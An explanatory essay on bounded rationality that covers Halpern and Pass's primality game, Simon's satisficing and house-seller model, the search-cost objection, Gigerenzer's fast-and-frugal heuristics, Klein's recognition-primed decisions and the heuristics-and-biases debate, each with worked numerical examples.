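# Bounded rationality and real-time decision-making: how agents act, cooperate and deceive without full deliberation

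## Why thinking time changes what counts as a rational choice

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited information, computation, memory and time. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s, and researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy now study it. People, firms and computer programs are all agents of this kind. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes today's AI agents as pursuing goals "under bounded resources". The older theory of rational choice, which bounded rationality amends, assumes that thinking takes no time or resources.

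The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass devised a game that shows the problem with that assumption (*Algorithmic Rationality*, 2014). A player receives a random odd number and must say whether it is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) or composite. A correct answer pays $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000. The player may also decline to answer and take $1. Most people could quickly work out that 91 is composite, since it is 7 × 13, but most would take the dollar if they had a thirty-digit number and no computer. Under standard theory, the rational choice is to work out the answer and collect $2, however long the number is.

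The standard theory is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

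In the primality game, a player gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer. A player who is right with probability p expects 2p − 1000(1 − p) dollars from answering, which exceeds $1 only if p is above 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. Roughly 3% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits (about thirty decimal digits) are prime, so a player who guesses "composite" without testing such a number loses about $27 on average.

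That leaves computing the answer, which can improve on declining by at most a dollar, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than a dollar. The simplest method is to try every odd divisor up to the square root of the number. At one division a second, this could take about 18 million years for a 100-bit number. A computer running faster methods can test far longer numbers almost at once. For this reason, Halpern and Pass (2011) stipulate in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* that the player has no computer. For a player with a computer, a harder problem such as factoring would make the same point.

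Two details complicate the claim that declining becomes sensible as the number grows. First, some tests take little effort even by hand. A third of odd numbers are divisible by 3, which the sum of the digits reveals, and a fifth end in 5. A player who answers "composite" when either test succeeds, and declines otherwise, earns about $1.47 on average, less a little effort. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, recommend this sort of policy, a "quick-and-dirty" algorithm that passes if no answer comes soon. Second, primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Among odd numbers longer than about 2,900 bits, fewer than one in 1,002 is prime, so answering "composite" without testing earns more on average than the dollar for declining. Declining therefore makes sense in the wide range between numbers small enough to work out and numbers this long, once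 the quick tests have failed.

Halpern and Pass bring thinking time into the theory by having the player choose a program instead of an answer. Utility then depends on the program's output and how long it runs. In their worked case, the number has 100 bits, and a program loses 2 units of utility if it runs for two units of time or more. No program can test such a number in less time than that. Computing the answer therefore yields 2 − 2 = 0, and the best program declines without reading the number. The model subtracts nothing for finding the best program, so it suits a player with long experience of the game better than a novice.

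For any given number, one of two trivial programs, "say prime" or "say composite", is correct and earns $2 without any calculation, but the player cannot tell which. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in 1967, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying would lead to paradox.

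Halpern and colleagues get around the problem by adding states of the world in which, for example, a composite number is prime. Philosophers call these impossible possible worlds. With them, a player can assign a probability to a mathematical claim as one would to rain. This kind of uncertainty is common. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that one can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Aaronson also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but few could immediately name the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions.

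### Four kinds of limit

The walker with the umbrella is uncertain because of missing information. No amount of thought will reveal whether it is going to rain, and expected utility theory was built for exactly this situation. The player with the thirty-digit number has all the information, since the digits determine the answer, but is still uncertain without the computation needed to work it out.

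Halpern and Pass use the example of a safe to show that information can be valuable because it reduces computation, even if it doesn't make any answer more likely. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1 million. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the first 20. Those digits leave every possible secret as probable as before, so by the usual measure they are worth nothing. But they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion (2⁴⁰) to about a million (2²⁰), so anyone who wanted the secret would pay for them.

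Memory, or how much an agent can hold in mind or carry forward from one moment to the next, is a separate limit. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later research suggests it may hold as few as four, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. An agent can be short of memory even if its computing power is unlimited. One tradition in game theory models players this way, as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states.

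A time limit comes from outside the agent. It depends on when the action has to happen or how fast its value falls with delay. A fast computer may have a millisecond to respond, while a slow human may have a year. Halpern and Pass also give a version of the primality game with a deadline. A correct answer is worth 10 and declining is worth 1, but running for more than 2²⁰ steps subtracts 10. Suppose a program is always right and has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. If it runs until it finishes, its expected value is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 0, or about 6.7. If it stops at the deadline and declines, its expected value is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 1 = 7.

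In the original game, with stakes of $2, $1,000 and $1, the player's only limit is computation. The player has all the relevant information, can use pencil and paper to make up for poor memory, and faces no deadline. Time matters only because the player could spend those hours on something else.

### Perfect and calculative rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes two easily confused standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes, at each instant, the action with the highest expected utility given the information it has so far. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it began deliberating, however long that takes. Neither standard requires the agent to know everything about the world, since expected utility depends on the agent's own beliefs. Some economic models also assume that the agent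 has complete information about its options and perfect foresight of their consequences.

Chess shows how far apart the two standards can be. Both players see the whole board, so the best move in any position follows from the rules, and a program could in principle find it by following every line of play to the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that the opening position allows about 10¹²⁰ such lines, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.) In *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) estimates that modern hardware with 100,000 processor cores would be perhaps 10⁸ times faster, which is still far too slow to be practical.

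Such a program is calculatively rational because it would eventually find the best move. But in a tournament, where a player whose clock runs out loses, it would forfeit every game without making a move. Russell and Subramanian distinguish this from perfect rationality by defining an agent by what it does at every tick of the clock, counting "nothing yet" as an action. A perfectly rational player makes the best move on the first tick. The exhaustive program would choose the same move only after an immense number of ticks, when it had already lost on time.

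No physical agent can match the perfectly rational player, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. On the first tick, any real machine or brain is still computing its choice. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist except in trivial environments. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, adds that the probabilities and utilities perfect rationality requires may contain too much information for any practical system to represent.

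Some philosophers still defend perfect rationality as an ideal. They argue that a theory of choice may begin with an agent that has no limits, as physics begins with frictionless surfaces, and that real agents should come as close to this ideal as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with the seemingly easy rule that one's beliefs should be consistent. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that 140 independent beliefs allow about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, and that a very fast computer would need 20 billion years to check them all. Defenders of the ideal reply that someone who checks more of their beliefs is still more rational than someone who checks fewer.

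That reply works only when checking takes little time. In the primality game, a player who spends years on trial division comes much closer to the ideal procedure than one who tries 3 and 5 and then takes the dollar, but ends up far worse off. The ideal is still useful for saying which answer is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much work to put into finding it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

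So far the agent has faced only nature, or a clock. When the result also depends on what another agent chooses, the standard theory needs one more idea, and the prisoner's dilemma is the usual place to meet it. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing and giving evidence. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

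| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets −3 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 2 either way, and the same holds for the second player. Two players who reason like this get −3 each, but they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

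A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and go from 3 to 5. If one cooperates and the other defects, that is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could switch and go from −5 to −3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would go from −3 to −5. In a game with one player, such as the primality game, an equilibrium is a best choice.

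A single round of the prisoner's dilemma takes almost no computation. Two comparisons settle it, and a faster or more patient reasoner would reach the same result. Reasoning through a repeated game takes more. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts Nash's comments on a draft of their report. Nash wrote that the result did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational, and that one reason not to expect the equilibrium over a hundred rounds was that people cannot reason backwards through a game that long.

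## Herbert Simon's bounded rationality

Nash thought a hundred-round game was too long for people to reason through. Herbert Simon built a theory of choice around limits of this kind. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that he first noticed them in 1934 and 1935 while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department shared the job and seemed to agree about its aims, but they argued constantly over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. Simon had learned from economics textbooks that they should shift money from one use to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. The two managers couldn't do this, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. They also saw playgrounds differently, one as a green space in a crowded city and the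 other as a place where children could play with adult help.

Simon first formally modeled choice under such conditions in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which grew out of a 1953 study for the RAND Corporation. The paper does not contain the phrase "bounded rationality", which Simon first used in 1957, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024).

Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, the calculations that expected utility theory requires when a choice is at all complex. He based his proposed replacement on everyday observation, not experiments, and did not claim that people always choose that way.

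### Good enough instead of best

The first simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory ones, with a payoff of 1, and unsatisfactory ones, with a payoff of 0, instead of giving every outcome its own payoff. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. The chooser searches until an option meets the aspiration level and then takes it, a procedure Simon called satisficing.

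In chess, this means looking for a good move instead of the best one. A player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's possible replies, and tries another move if any reply would prevent that outcome. Simon tested this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. The shortcut depends on players being able to recognize a fair share of won positions as won.

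The second simplification is that the chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another. The order of search therefore matters. If two moves both force mate, the player will choose whichever comes to mind first, and Simon admitted he had no theory to predict which that would be.

A fixed aspiration level may be so high that no option meets it and the search never ends, or so low that almost any option is accepted. Simon therefore let the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A chooser can also respond to failure by looking for new options, and Simon described choosers who do this as more persistent. He gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no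 way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options offered, and tried to invent safer ones.

Satisficing also works when a chooser has several goals and no common measure for them. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. To maximize utility, they would need to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer sets a minimum for each and takes the first job that meets them all. The drawback is that a satisficer rejects a job slightly below one minimum, however good it is otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machine learning engineers do something similar. They may maximize a program's accuracy while requiring only that its running time and rate of false alarms stay within set limits.

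### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would then count as equally satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one after another and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller therefore needs an acceptance price, which is the lowest offer they will take that day.

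An appendix to the 1955 paper works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probability of every possible offer on every future day. It equals the amount that the seller can expect to get, on average, by refusing today's offer and choosing optimally from then on:

acceptance price today = expected sale price if the house does not sell today.

The seller can calculate this by starting from the last day and working backwards. Suppose the house must sell within three days and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $13,000, $16,000 or $25,000. On the third day the seller has to accept any offer, which is worth $18,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below $18,000, which leaves only the $25,000 offer acceptable. At the start of the second day, the seller can then expect an average of (18,000 + 18,000 + 25,000) / 3, or about $20,333,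 which is the acceptance price for the first day. By following this plan, the seller gets about $21,889 on average.

A satisficer with a fixed acceptance price of $15,000 would take either $16,000 or $25,000 on the first two days, and any offer on the third. This brings in about $20,222 on average, which is $1,667 (about 8%) less than the best plan, but the satisficer doesn't need to know any probabilities.

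The optimal plan is best only if those probabilities are right. Suppose instead that nobody will pay $25,000, and that each day's offer is equally likely to be $13,000 or $16,000. A seller who follows the plan will refuse even $16,000 on the first two days and end up with $14,500 on average. The satisficer will average $15,625.

Simon expected a seller without reliable probabilities to pick a price that is sure to attract a buyer by some later date, start with a much higher acceptance price, and adjust it after seeing what people offer. A seller who began at $20,000 and received offers of $13,000 and $16,000 might lower the acceptance price to $15,000 and accept the next offer of $16,000.

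Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, found a similar division in more than 60 years of research. Satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, but it can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the chooser does not know them.

### An organism looking for food

Simon's 1955 paper was about the chooser's limits. In a 1956 sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he turned to the chooser's environment and asked how little thinking an organism could get by with. He imagined an organism that needs only food. It can store a limited amount of energy, see a short distance, and move around a maze of branching paths with food at a few random points. It rests when it has enough energy. When it is hungry, it heads for any food it can see. If it sees none, it picks a path at random and looks again.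 *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* treats the energy level at which the organism stops searching as its aspiration level.

Four numbers determine whether the organism survives until its next meal:

- p, the proportion of branch points that have food
- d, the number of paths leading on from each branch point
- v, the number of moves ahead that the organism can see
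- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

Each move brings dᵛ new branch points into view. Food that comes into view is v moves away, so the organism must see it with at least v moves to spare, which leaves H − v moves for exploring. During those moves it sees (H − v)dᵛ new points. Each of them lacks food with probability 1 − p, and the organism starves only if they all do. Its chance of surviving is therefore:

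P(survival) = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ).

Simon also turned the idea into fiction. In *A short story by Herbert Simon*, which appeared online in 2020, a man called Hugo lives in an endless series of rooms, a few of which contain a dining table. Each room has four or five exits with glass doors, and he can see through five or six doors in a row. When he is hungry, he looks through each door, and if he sees no food, he walks through one and looks again. He usually finds a table within an hour or two.

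For a rough version of Hugo's situation, let d be 4 and v be 5, and suppose that one room in 10,000 has food and that he can walk through 55 rooms before starving. Each move reveals 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms, so he can inspect 51,200 rooms in 50 moves. The chance that none of them has food is about 0.6%, so he has about a 99.4% chance of reaching his next meal. His chance of surviving a hundred meals would be only about 55%. If he could last for 105 moves instead of 55, that chance would rise above 99%.

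Better eyesight helps even more, because v is an exponent in the formula. If Hugo could see six rooms ahead, his risk of starving before the next meal would fall to about one in 500 million, but if he could see only one, he would have a 2% chance of surviving. The formula assumes that every move reveals new places, which is not true of an animal that wanders back and forth across open ground. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer simulation of the organism, shows that both vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare.

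When Hugo can't see any food, every door is equally promising, so a more elaborate way of choosing between them wouldn't help him. If smells or signs pointed towards the tables, an organism that could interpret them would do better. Simon extended the model to an organism with several needs, such as hunger and thirst. It can deal with them as they arise and doesn't need a utility function to weigh food against water.

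The same rule can fail in a different environment. If only one room in 100,000 had food, Hugo's chance of reaching his next meal would fall from 99.4% to about 40%, although his method of choosing would be just as sensible. In 1990 Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing ability of the person or animal doing it as the other. Explaining the behavior requires looking at both. Later research on fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple rules that suit particular environments, developed this idea.

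### Substantive and procedural rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behavior is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists had mostly studied the first and psychologists the second.

Simon's example of substantive rationality is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. Once the prices and nutritional requirements are known, the correct answer does not depend on who is looking for it. Someone interested in procedural rationality would study the method of finding the diet and how much work it takes.

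For some problems, the main difficulty is how to find the answer. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through 20 cities and back has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. Telling him to take the shortest one doesn't help if he can't find it. Simon argued that a theory of rationality for such problems should be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. He thought that computers would never find the best route for large problems. Specialized programs have since done so for tens of thousands of cities, by ruling out most routes without examining them.

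This distinction helps separate bounded rationality from irrationality. The economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximizing utility, which, as Simon noted, would make all bounded rationality irrational. But psychologists tend to reserve the word for impulsive behavior without enough thought. The house seller who accepts $16,000 is not irrational in that sense, because the seller has a goal, uses the available information, and has a reason to stop searching.

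Some mistakes, however, are not sensible responses to limited computing power. Simon described experiments in which people tried to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X's and 30% O's. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time with no effort, but almost nobody did it. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at RAND. Most people looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time, which made them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Looking for patterns may be a good habit in a world that has them, but in these experiments it took more effort and produced worse predictions.

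Simon's encyclopedia entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) includes limits on computational capacity as well as limits on knowledge. The term therefore covers a chess player who has all the facts but can't compute all their consequences, as well as a house seller who lacks some of the facts.

Research on chess players gave Simon some of his best evidence about decision procedures. Studies by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others found that experts seldom consider as many as 100 lines of play before moving. They recognize familiar patterns of pieces, remember what to do about them, and stop when a move seems good enough for the position. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested this last idea with data on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players. In their model, players satisfice, and they misjudge complex moves more often than simple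 ones. Some of the model's predictions about how complexity affects choice are the opposite of those made by maximization models, and the data supported the satisficing model.

### The objection from search costs

Many economists accept that people stop searching early but deny that this requires a new theory. Their argument has four steps:

1. Searching has costs, such as time, money and lost opportunities.
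2. These costs can be measured on the same scale as the payoff, so each option has a value after the cost of finding it.
3. A rational agent keeps searching as long as the expected gain from one more look exceeds its cost, and then stops.
4. In problems like the house sale, this amounts to taking the first option above some threshold. A satisficer whose aspiration level equals that threshold is therefore maximizing utility, and a satisficer with a different level is making a mistake.

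George Stigler made the argument influential in 1961 with the example of a used-car buyer, who should visit dealers until the expected saving from another visit no longer covers its cost. Some economists now treat bounded rationality in general as optimization under constraints. On this view, people still maximize utility, but within their limits.

In the house sale, for example, suppose each day of waiting costs the seller $3,000. On the second day, waiting is then worth $18,000 − $3,000 = $15,000, which becomes that day's best acceptance price. On the first day, the best acceptance price is about $15,667. On both days the seller should accept $16,000 and refuse $13,000, exactly as the satisficer with a $15,000 aspiration level does.

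Simon agreed with the mathematics. His own appendix had shown how to calculate the best acceptance price six years before Stigler's paper, and he thought a satisficer's aspiration level might settle at the optimal level in the long run. He disagreed with the second and third steps as an account of what real choosers can do. To set the threshold correctly, the seller must know the cost of waiting and the probability of every future offer, and then do the calculation. This is harder than the original problem, which was already too hard for someone who resorts to satisficing. In 1955 Simon had already written that a chooser "does not in general know these costs", and that this was why simpler models were useful.

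A small error in the estimated cost of waiting can change whether the seller should accept an offer. If waiting costs $2,500 a day instead of $3,000, the lowest price the seller should accept on the first day is about $16,333, so the seller should refuse $16,000. Few sellers could say which figure is closer to their own costs. They could investigate, but that would also take time, and they would have to decide how long to investigate. This regress is a problem for any theory that requires agents to optimize their own thinking.

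A defender of the objection can reply that sellers don't need to do the calculation, as long as they behave as if they had. Milton Friedman took this view of economic theories in general, holding that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Simon answered that researchers can check the assumptions directly by watching people make decisions, sometimes second by second. He also argued that some of the predictions that seem to support maximization follow from other theories too. For example, people usually buy less of something when its price rises, but Becker had shown that this would happen under many other decision rules, because a higher price reduces what people can afford.

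Simon's reply succeeds against the claim that satisficers are really carrying out an optimal search, but is less effective against the claim that optimal search is the right standard for judging them. When waiting is free and the probabilities are right, the $15,000 seller loses $1,667 on average, and we can see this loss only by comparing the seller's plan with the best one. Simon accepted that comparing the rationality of two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

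Simon did not use such a standard to build a general theory of how limited agents should choose, and Russell and Subramanian criticized his work for this. They considered satisficing useful for describing how people and firms behave, but said Simon had developed "no general prescriptive framework". Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as given. In the house sale, they could work out whether $15,000 or $18,000 was the better threshold, but not whether a seller with a certain amount of time and computing power should use a threshold at all, rather than spend a day studying recent sales or follow another procedure.

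Giarlotta and Petralia suggest that economists were slow to take up Simon's ideas partly because the ideas also lacked optimization and formal axioms. They add that what counts as satisfactory varies so much between situations that it may be unclear what the theory predicts. An economist who can choose the aspiration level after seeing the result can explain almost any choice. The chess study avoids this problem because its model makes predictions that the data could have contradicted.

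## Simple rules in place of deliberation

Simon's house seller can act well knowing only an acceptance price and the day's offer. Since the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have looked for other rules this simple, and for the environments in which they work. They call these rules fast-and-frugal heuristics, meaning simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information.

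### Catching a ball

To calculate where a ball will land, a fielder would need its distance, speed and angle, the air resistance, the wind and the spin. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a rule that needs none of these. It works once the ball is high in the air:

1. Fix your gaze on the ball.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays the same.

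Geometry explains why this gaze heuristic works. If the ball is h metres above eye level and the player looks up at an angle θ, the ball is h / tan θ metres away along the ground. At 45 degrees the distance equals the height, so a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away and a ball 5 metres up is 5 metres away. If the player keeps the angle constant, the distance shrinks to zero as the ball comes down. A player who can't run fast enough to hold the angle will miss.

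A player who uses the gaze heuristic reaches the landing point at the same moment as the ball. This differs from the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of a player who behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", because a player who had solved them could run straight to the landing point and wait. Experiments have found that players rely on heuristics of this sort, as do dogs chasing Frisbees. People can also use the rule deliberately. If a runway rises in a pilot's windscreen, it is too far away to glide to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the airline pilots who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 used the rule to work out that they could not reach a runway.

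### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied a rule for judging which of two things is larger, and tested it on the populations of German cities. The rule relies on cues, which are facts that hint at the answer. A cue's validity is how often it correctly indicates the larger city when the two cities differ on that cue. For example, when only one of the two cities has a team in the top soccer league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

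Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that separates the two cities, and picks the city that cue favors. The cue validities below come from the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, but the two cities being compared are invented.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 91% | No | No |
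| Top-league soccer team | 87% | Yes | No |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | No | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | Yes | Yes |

The first two cues don't separate the cities. The third favors A, so the search stops and the answer is A. Tallying, which counts the cues in each city's favor, would choose B by three to two. Weighting each cue by its validity would also favor B, by 2.26 to 1.58.

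In an earlier step of the full rule, someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. Among 26 students at the University of Chicago, this would have given the right answer about 80% of the time. Someone who recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use this step for about half of all pairs and must guess the rest, so they score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If they had heard of every city, they would have to guess every time and score only 50%.

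### Comparisons with regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with tallying and with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights all the cues and allows for overlap between them. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

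Someone must rank the cues before the rule can be used, and critics object that counts of the rule's effort leave out this work. In this test, however, the ranking added little to the score. A version that tried cues in random order, using only whether each cue counted for or against an option, still scored 64.7%.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers calculated the regression weights from the same cities they used for the test. The result therefore shows how well each method describes known data, not how well it predicts. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a proper test of prediction on 20 sets of data, half of them from a regression textbook. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half:

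| Method | Average cues used | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best method on the data it was fitted to but the worst on new data. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tried stronger competitors on the city problem, including a small neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. The test set included the cities used for learning, which favors methods that memorize. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. All of these samples were small, with at most 83 cities.

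### Why ignoring information can help

When a method predicts a number, its average squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is random variation that no method can predict. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. A method that always predicts 19 has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its squared error is 1. A method that predicts 17 after half of its samples and 23 after the other half has no bias but a variance of 9, so its squared error is 9.

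Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves followed the samples more closely, but polynomials of degree 4, which are fairly simple, predicted best. The more flexible curves predicted worse because they also fitted the random variation in each sample. In an artificial example where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, curves of degree 2 predicted better than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curves could match the true pattern.

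Take-the-best keeps variance low by judging each cue on its own. A "greedy" version works out each cue's validity again, using only the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. This describes known data better, but each estimate depends on fewer pairs and so varies more between samples. On the city problem, the greedy version predicted worse. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues, it predicted better. (The formula above is exact only for squared error. When answers are simply right or wrong, as with the cities, bias and variance combine in a more complicated way.)

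In some environments, take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping early. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, list three conditions under which simple heuristics can be accurate. One is noncompensatoriness, which means that each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. If the correct weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the first cue that separates two options always gives the same answer as a weighted sum of all four.

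These results do not show that throwing information away is the best way to reduce variance. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) built a range of models running from ordinary regression to heuristics such as take-the-best. The models in between, which used every cue but gave some less influence, predicted best in all their simulations. So the case for using take-the-best rather than a well-chosen statistical method still depends partly on how little effort take-the-best requires.

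### How fire commanders decide

Fire commanders often can't compare options. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points. At over 80% of these, the commander had recognized a familiar kind of situation and known a typical response. At fewer than 12%, they found signs that the commander had compared two or more options.

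Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Recognizing the situation brings an action to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the commander does it, and otherwise changes it or thinks of another. In one case a rescue team had to lift a woman from the supports of a road sign below an overpass. Its leader imagined using one harness, saw that it wouldn't work, then rejected a second in the same way before settling on a ladder belt. This is satisficing, with experience determining which option the commander considers first.

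Interviews like these are good evidence of what commanders noticed, what they were trying to do, and whether they remember weighing alternatives, but weaker evidence that they compared no options. People forget options they dismissed in a second, can't report thinking they were never aware of, and may tell a tidier story once they know how the fire ended. Radio recordings can confirm when a commander gave an order, but not what else the commander considered. The study also didn't test whether commanders who compared options would have done worse.

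Klein and colleagues later asked chess players to think aloud while choosing moves, a method that relies less on memory. The first moves the players thought of were much better than legal moves picked at random. This supports the idea that a skilled person's first option is often good enough to take.

### The dispute over heuristics and biases

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments in the 1970s made heuristics famous in psychology, studied them mainly as sources of systematic error. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says the taxi was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colors correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the probability that the taxi was Blue at 80%. But the witness would correctly report a Blue taxi in 0.15 × 0.8 = 12% of cases and mistake a Green one for Blue in 0.85 × 0.2 = 17%.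 The witness therefore says "Blue" in 29% of cases, and the probability that the taxi was Blue is 12/29, or about 41%.

Gigerenzer and his supporters reply that such errors often depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In another problem, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When one researcher asked about frequency instead of probability, the share of people making the mistake fell from 77% to 27%.

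Both sides accept that heuristics are biased and often useful, but they disagree about what makes a judgment bad. Kahneman and Tversky count an answer as an error if it breaks the laws of probability, while Gigerenzer asks whether a rule gives quick and accurate answers in the environments where people use it. He also objects that labels such as "availability" (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) are too vague to predict what people will do, unlike a procedure such as take-the-best. Kahneman and Tversky considered the dispute largely a matter of terminology.

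The comparisons with regression refute the assumption, held by many researchers, that heuristics always give up accuracy to save effort. On the taxi problem, however, the usual answer of 80% is also wrong by Gigerenzer's standard. If the stated figures hold for accidents at night, the taxi will not turn out to be Blue 80% of the time.

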